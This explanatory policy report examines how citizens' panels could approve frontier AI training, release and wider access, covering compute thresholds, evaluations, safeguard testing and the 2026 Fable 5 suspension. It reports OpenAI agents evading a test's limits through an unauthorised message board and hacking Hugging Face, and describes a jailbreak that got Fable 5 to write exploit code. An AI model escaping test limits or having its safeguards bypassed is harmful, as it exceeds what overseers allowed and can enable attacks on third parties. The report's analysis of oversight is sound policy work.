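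Other research does hold compute fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the gains at the frontier may differ. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would achieve after three years what required 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

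Policymakers therefore have to choose whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising it as developers use more compute. Catching every model above a fixed level of danger would instead mean lowering it as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues see the same difficulty with their own limits, and would restrict research on better algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

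### What a compute threshold misses

Developers can also make a model much more capable after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards successful answers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differed little in pre-training loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages.

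Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that models with the same pre-training loss have improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this held for the leading companies, a cap on pre-training loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would hold, especially if a cap pushed companies to put more effort into the later stages.

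*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) repeats Pistillo and Villalobos's list of four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of one, expand a smaller model into a larger one, or use more compute each time the model runs. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or tries many answers.

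Lawmakers can close some of these gaps. The EU Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data towards its training-compute total, the draft treaty sets a separate limit for post-training, and ControlAI would license significant upgrades to approved models. Computing during use is harder to cover because it happens after the developer has applied to train the model. In a comparison of EU, US and British rules, Ansari found that none of the threshold regimes imposed any duty based on computing during use.

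Pachocki proposes limiting loss instead of compute. Developers would promise not to push loss below a certain level until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would catch gains in pre-training efficiency but still miss post-training. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan warned that companies held back in pre-training would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Companies also measure loss on their own code and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not comparable.

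Loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, would work better for a citizens' panel as a rule for when to stop training than as a rule for when a company must apply for approval, since nobody can measure it until training has begun. The panel could compare a company's new model with its previous ones on the same scale, without needing a common scale for the whole industry.

### The cost of refusing or pausing

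Refusal is least disruptive before training, when the developer has not yet paid for the run and there are no weights to steal. The developer can use the chips for other work and apply again with a better plan. Even so, the public may lose a useful model, and the company may already have paid for buildings and power. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest runs could require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. If a panel met only after a data centre on that scale was ready, it would face much of the pressure it would face before release.

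A developer can also pause a run and resume it later, because it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights. The draft treaty would let the international agency ask for checkpoints and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief points out that they named no outside verifier. A citizens' panel with the power to order a pause would need inspectors to check whether the company had obeyed.

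As a run continues, the developer spends more money and the saved weights become more valuable to a thief. After 29 days of the 90-day run, those weights would represent 10^26 FLOP of training. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The third level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but resisting the most capable governments would take the fifth. Refusing permission on security grounds therefore makes most sense before the developer has saved any weights.

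### Deciding early without a model to examine

The best reason for a panel to decide before training is that some risks begin before release. Someone may steal the weights, and the developer may use the model to speed up its own AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. A panel that first met to consider release would have had no say over either risk.

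Governments could instead address these risks by setting security standards for every large training run and requiring tests before a company's own staff use the model. Inspectors could apply these rules without asking citizens to judge each application, and they would have a real model to test. This alternative is convincing only if the developer can keep the model secure and under control during the tests. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to align a superhuman system with human values, so they believe testing one after training would be too late. People who expect the next model to resemble the last one have much less reason to refuse it in advance.

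The main objection to training approval is that panel members would have no model to examine. They would be voting on a forecast from the company seeking approval, which might not itself foresee the model's abilities. Belfield accepts part of this objection, explaining that governments use compute thresholds because people often learn what a system can do only after training or even release.

Members could still examine the company's record. They could ask how closely its previous model's abilities matched the forecast in the previous application, and whether the company stopped when it had promised to. A company with accurate forecasts might get permission for the whole run, while one that had been badly wrong might have to return for approval after the first third. The record would be most useful when each model was a modest step beyond the last. After a jump like the one in early 2026,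 even an honest company's record would be a weaker guide to its next model, and the panel would have reason to approve shorter stages.

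## Approving a model before its release

Once a model exists, a citizens' panel can ask what it does, not just what the developer expected before training. Its members would still have only indirect evidence of whether the model will hurt anyone: test results for its abilities and safeguards, reports from outside testers, and the developer's written argument that release is safe enough.

### What a capability evaluation measures

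In a capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks that represent something they worry about and count how many it completes. A common hacking test is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also uses a simulated network called The Last Ones, which has 32 milestones on the way to a complete attack.

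Success in a test is good evidence that the model has the ability being tested, at least on a practice system. Failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or stopped it too soon. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Testers often work on an unfinished version of a model. Anthropic gave the institute two versions of its model Mythos Preview, and the institute published its initial evaluation on the older one. The newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. A citizens' panel should therefore ask whether the test report covers the version the company wants to release.

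### How scores change with computing

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's scores rise when it can use more computing on each task. They tested up to 12 frontier models on seven sets of tasks and limited the total number of tokens a model could read and write in each attempt. The limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens, mostly far above the usual ones. A model could summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up and submit up to 999 answers in one attempt.

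The table gives the average gain on five of the seven sets when the limit rose from its usual level to the level in the study.

| Test | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
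| TerminalBench | Computer tasks by typed command | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The hacking results matter more for a release decision. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models that the institute tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues judged this from the last doubling of the limit:

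g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here cap is the token limit, y is the score at a given number of tokens, and g is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. A model counted as still improving if g was at least 1. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks with 25 million tokens and 62 per cent with 50 million. Then g is 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6. If the score kept rising at that rate, an attacker who used ten times as many tokens could expect the model to solve about 69 per cent, while the test report would show 62.

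On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently reached the limit of its abilities, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off because it was already completing most of the attack.

Newer models usually scored higher with large token budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A regulator that kept last year's token limit might therefore underestimate this year's model by more than it underestimated last year's. McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods and treat their results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

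Their method may also have overstated the models' abilities, because the testers told the model when it had succeeded at a hacking task. That seems fair for hacking, since an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but less fair for a biological recipe, which takes laboratory work to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 when they did not.

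A panel would learn more from a graph of test scores against the computing power used than from a single score. As McFadyen and colleagues point out, the low end of the graph shows what people with few resources could do with the model, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. Members could then ask who might pay for that much computing power, a question they can discuss without knowing how the test works.

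### Tests of safeguards

A model with a dangerous ability may still be safe enough to release if users cannot get it to use that ability. Testers check this by trying to jailbreak the model. A single success shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, and the developer can then try to fix them.

A model's safeguards can withstand every test before release and still fail in use. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get past them, chosen at random from the kinds that users will make, and none works. The true success rate could still be one in a thousand, because at that rate 3,000 failures in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time. A million attempts by users would then produce about 1,000 successes. Real attackers also do better than random attempts, because they share methods and refine those that nearly work. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton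 (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Fable 5 had already been through safety evaluations when another company found the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension in June 2026.

### The developer's argument and its reviewers

In a written safety argument, the developer explains how the test results support its conclusion. It might argue that the model cannot help with one kind of attack, that safeguards will block most requests for help with another, and that the company will notice in time any requests that get through. The written argument lets panel members see what the conclusion depends on. If it depends on four independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81 per cent. Members can ask what would happen if one of the claims were false, even if none of them could test it.

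A safety argument covers only the dangers that its writers thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. It also says that in risk management, an organisation usually decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risks. A panel would do well to follow the same order, because if members saw the model's scores first, the developer could argue that those scores were acceptable, whatever they were.

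Outside reviewers can check such an argument against material that the public never sees. For the *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed both the argument and the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence that included Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of the company's internal review, and five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report. A reviewer with this much access could tell a panel whether the missing passages change the conclusion, without revealing their contents.

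### How much access outsiders get

Developers have used outside testers for several years. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Before GPT-5's release, outside teams examined its ability to attack computer systems and plan laboratory work, and looked for deception. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, lists a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026 in its *Scheming research*. Apollo compared the model with unreleased versions and with earlier OpenAI models.

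In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave independent evaluators more access. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

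These limits could matter a good deal to a panel. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on November 30, the British MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not say whether the redactions hid anything that would change a reader's mind, and outsiders cannot easily judge that. The effect of a delay is easier to assess, since a report that appears after the panel votes cannot influence the vote. A release law could require evaluators to give the panel their full findings in confidence before it votes, while allowing redactions and delays in the public version.

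### The American order of June 2026

The United States has a voluntary government review of AI models before release. President Trump established it on June 2 by signing the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

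The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The 30 days are a maximum and come before this limited release, although the technology news site The Next Web described the arrangement as a review 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum wait before the public gets the model.

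Section 3 of the executive order ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers keep control over when they release their models. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

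The order may still make compulsory review easier to introduce. WilmerHale expects that its provisions may be included in government purchasing standards and contracts. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, stresses how extensive an administrative system the order sets up despite its voluntary form. Congress could later add a power of refusal. The current system would suit a lay body badly, because members without security clearance could not see the benchmark results. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

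### The gaps in British law

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public testers of frontier models, but no law obliges developers to let it test anything. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements. It pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

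Four of the gaps directly concern release. The committee found too few controls on how companies contain a model and what they do with it internally, including during training. It also found that developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and there are not enough safeguards for irreversible releases.

Filling only one of these gaps would do little for a panel. If members could refuse a release but not demand evidence, they would have to trust the company or refuse out of caution. With evidence but no power to stop the release, they could only advise. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a parliamentary question from January about how ministers could delay or prohibit a model that the institute thought might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The committee still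 listed the lack of this power as a gap ten months later.

On November 30 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, presented four principles for AI as the start of an international conversation. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Even a British law would have limited reach, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. A British panel could keep a hosted model from customers in Britain but could not stop the company from offering it elsewhere.

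### Risks that begin before release

*AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, to the minister for AI, describes a case of harm from unreleased models. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents internally, so a rule about customers' access would not have covered what they did.

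Companies also use their models to speed up their own AI research, and a company could keep using a model this way after a panel refused to approve its release. The public would have no access to the model, while the company might use it to gain on competitors that had released theirs.

A release law could deal with this by letting the panel attach conditions to internal use when it refuses a model. Someone else would have to monitor the company before the panel met. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how such monitoring could work. Participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to cover a company rather than a particular release, and to be repeated periodically. The companies approved which non-public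 facts METR could disclose. Participation was voluntary, but a law could make such inspections compulsory.

Records of internal use would also help a panel vote on release, because a company's engineers working with the model for months comes closer to real use than any test does. If the model had repeatedly got around its restrictions during that time, members would have good reason to refuse approval, whatever its benchmark scores.

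### The dispute over compulsory review

Sexton wants the United States to review every frontier model before release and block those that fail. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models that developers submit, but it has a budget of $15 million, and developers can stop cooperating at any time. Sexton would give it at least $100 million a year. CAISI could then decide on releases itself, or the government could license private auditors to verify developers' claims.

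Two members of Congress have drafted bills that take the second approach. Under one of them, the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide whether to block a model before it reached the public. Developers would also pay their own auditors, who might approve models without proper scrutiny.

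In May 2026, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued against any such requirement in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He wants Congress to fund more testing by CAISI but leave it voluntary. One of his reasons is that developers release new models within months, while federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Sexton concedes that agencies can be very slow. A legal deadline would shorten the wait, but an understaffed reviewer would then approve models it had barely examined, so CAISI's budget matters as much as its powers.

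Castro also expects politics to take over once companies need permission. He suggests that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have looked very different if the government could have held up the company's models. Sexton replies that the White House already decides which models reach the market, through executive orders and export controls, and that a law with known criteria would be more even-handed. Voluntary testing did not prevent an abrupt political decision in June, which supports Sexton's argument. But Sexton also admits that an agency with the power to refuse would be open to pressure from the White House. A randomly selected panel would be harder for a president to threaten or reward, though officials could still influence it by choosing its experts and writing its briefings.

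Castro's comparison with free speech is less convincing. He likens models to publications, which American law generally punishes only after they do harm. That works when a court can identify the person responsible and compensation can repair the damage. Neither is likely after an epidemic or an attack on many hospitals at once.

Castro's strongest point is that a refusal in one country leaves foreign models available, including open-weight ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated its new model V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. If that gap is typical, refusing an American model would delay access to its abilities by a few months. Castro wants to focus on repairing insecure software instead. The delay could help with that if the people doing the repairs can use the model in the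 meantime, as the trusted partners in the June order do.

### Hosted and open-weight release

The panel can approve a hosted model provisionally. Sexton wants release decisions to be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and a company that runs the model on its own machines can comply. It can fix a jailbreak, close an account or limit how many tokens a customer uses on a task. Tests of the model with its safeguards on are therefore relevant to what the public will get.

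After an open-weight release, the developer can do none of this. Users can remove the safeguards, retrain the model on harmful material and spend as much on computing as they can afford. To imitate them, testers would have to evaluate the model without its safeguards, after hostile retraining, and with a much larger token limit. A panel should also demand a lower risk than it would accept for a hosted model, since it could not correct a mistake.

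The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users cannot simply switch off this safeguard, but those with suitable data might be able to teach the model some of what Moonshot left out. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement.

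Moonshot released the model on October 23, 2026, but the weights became public only on November 4, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A law could require separate approval for each step, since only the second is irreversible. The panel, or a regulator acting for it, could allow hosted access first and decide on the weights after seeing how people used the model. Twelve days would be too short to learn much, so the law would need to set a longer interval. This would delay researchers and companies that want to run the model on their own machines, but they could use the hosted version in the meantime.

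No American or British panel could have decided whether to approve Kimi K3.1 Pro for release. Only China, or an international agreement that China had joined, could have required Moonshot to ask permission before November 4. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights.

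## Approving wider access after release

Scale-up approval would let a citizens' panel judge a hosted model by what its first users had done with it. The best test of this idea so far came in 2026, when officials and company staff made several decisions about wider access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, some within hours.

### What a developer can widen

A developer can widen access to a released model by adding users, opening it to new countries, connecting it to more tools, or letting it work for longer without a person approving each step. Who the new users are may matter more than how many there are, since fifty security teams that the company has vetted are a smaller risk than fifty strangers.

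Lower prices also widen access. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed that someone who can afford more tokens can get more out of a model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for a later model in the same line, so the same budget now buys about three times as many tokens.

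Safeguards can differ between users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program blocks fewer requests from qualifying security professionals, and since October 2026 it has had three tiers of access.

### How a staged release works

In a staged release, the developer offers a model to a small group, watches what happens, and then widens access, changes the model or stops. OpenAI used an early form of this in 2019 for GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied possible misuse. Each release made that version's weights public, so OpenAI could not withdraw it afterward and could only hold back the larger versions.

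Each stage can produce evidence for the next decision. Usage records show what people do with the model and how often its safeguards block legitimate work. Incident reports describe harm and near misses. Attempts at misuse show where the safeguards are weak, provided the developer keeps its records long enough to investigate. Anthropic required customers' Fable data to be kept for 30 days for this purpose, and admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy caused real problems with customers. Outside researchers can also test the product people actually use.

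At each stage of release, the developer mostly learns how the people given access use the model. Vetted security teams reveal little about what criminals would do with it. Rare problems are also easy to miss in a small group. If one user in 100,000 would cause a serious incident, a stage with 10,000 users has only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 300,000 users. A panel should therefore ask who the first users were, as well as whether anything went wrong.

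### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

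By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and repairing the flaws was now the slow part of the work. A panel would want to know this, because giving the model to more teams adds little safety if nobody has time to fix the flaws they find.

Unauthorized users also got access during the first stage. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside vendors.

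In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives computing capacity and security as the reasons. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". The White House had in effect refused wider access, though no law required Anthropic to seek its approval.

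On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would extend access to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off access quickly when the government asked. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* adds that Anthropic took several days to name the added organisations, and that officials began to consider export controls in the meantime.

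### Three days in public

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with fewer. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It says it doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch. Testers from the company, the American and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

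Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a narrower one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At about 1 pm the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. A formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

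The order imposed export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationalities, so it blocked everyone's access. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

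Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

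### Two accounts of the evidence

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous this was.

According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround "opened the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. We Got This Covered, relaying a Politico report, cites a senior White House official as saying that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler also said other departments had not reviewed the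 order and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which was essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had elicited routine defensive work and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

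Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused a fix and that officials had given it no details. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway, while Anthropic says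 the government had explicitly approved the release. Both of these claims could be true, since Anthropic had said at the launch that some jailbreaks were likely.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. Its central claim is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it by giving the same code to other models. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. It also says that researchers at CAISI, which assesses models for the Commerce Department, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That would be hard to reconcile with the order, but it is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view.

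Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily bypass those safeguards, the risk would prompt a government to intervene in any other technology. This is the government's best argument, and it does not depend on the particular flaws Amazon found. Amazon's report showed that one kind of request could get through but, at least on Anthropic's evidence, not that the more dangerous kinds could.

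### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a named list of organisations. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Officials were evidently more willing to trust chosen users with a model that had weaker safeguards than to trust the public with one that had stronger safeguards.

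Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users that the model now also refused basic biology questions.

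Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", so the outcome was much like a scale-up approval. But Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. A panel would need to publish its reasons so that the next developer could tell what to fix before applying.

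Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos mainly by limiting what users can do with it. From August 21, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access because a malicious user cannot steer the model towards an attack. In November, direct access to Mythos 5.2 was still limited to vetted security and life-science organisations.

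### What a panel could have done in June

Access ended less than five hours after the formal order, about as quickly as anyone could hope to withdraw a product, but the withdrawal was still disruptive. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents for hidden connections to the models. Businesses could switch to Opus 4.8, but might first have to check it against their own rules and their promises to customers.

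An order meant to prevent attacks can make some of them harder to stop, because some of the people who lose access are defenders. Herald Business reported that Korean members of Project Glasswing, including the country's internet security agency, had joined barely ten days before losing access. The Japanese government, which had hoped to use the models for its own cybersecurity, turned to OpenAI and Google.

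No citizens' panel could have met within 90 minutes. A law would have to let an official briefly suspend a model and then bring the case to the panel. Its members would have had a technical report that few people had seen and two incompatible accounts of what it meant. They would have needed neutral testers, not just discussion, to find out whether the jailbreak let anyone do harm that they could not do with other available models.

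A common scale for jailbreaks would help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A panel could decide in advance what score justifies a suspension and leave the scoring to testers. It should not leave the design of the scale to the developers, who would then be helping to decide when a government may suspend their own products.

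### Which changes need approval

Developers change their products too often for a panel to vote on every change or new customer. A law could instead require approval when the number of users passes a limit, when a new kind of user gets access, or when the developer loosens a safeguard. The table applies these three triggers to the main changes in access to Mythos and Fable.

| Change | At least doubles the users? | Admits a new kind of user? | Loosens safeguards? |
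|---|---|---|---|
| April plan to go from about 50 organisations to 120 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| June 2, about 50 organisations to 200 | Yes | Yes, organisations abroad | No |
| June 9, Fable 5 for the public | Yes | Yes, anyone | No, the public version had stronger ones |
| August 21, Mythos 5 scans for business customers | Probably | Yes, ordinary businesses | No, users receive only the results |
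| October 6, three tiers for security professionals | Unclear | No | Yes |

A rule based only on safeguards would not have covered the release of Fable 5, by far the largest expansion, and one based only on the number of users might not have covered the October change. A law would probably need all three triggers, though it could let a regulator handle cases like the August one, where the developer gives more people access to the model but less power over it.

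A developer can avoid a numerical trigger by growing in small steps. Suppose a law required approval for any single increase of more than 50 per cent. Anthropic could have added 50 organisations to a list of 111, an increase of 45 per cent, without approval, and could have done something similar the following month. A company could also avoid the rule unintentionally. A popular product that starts with 1 million users and grows by 20 per cent a month has 8.9 million after a year, and no single month's growth would require approval.

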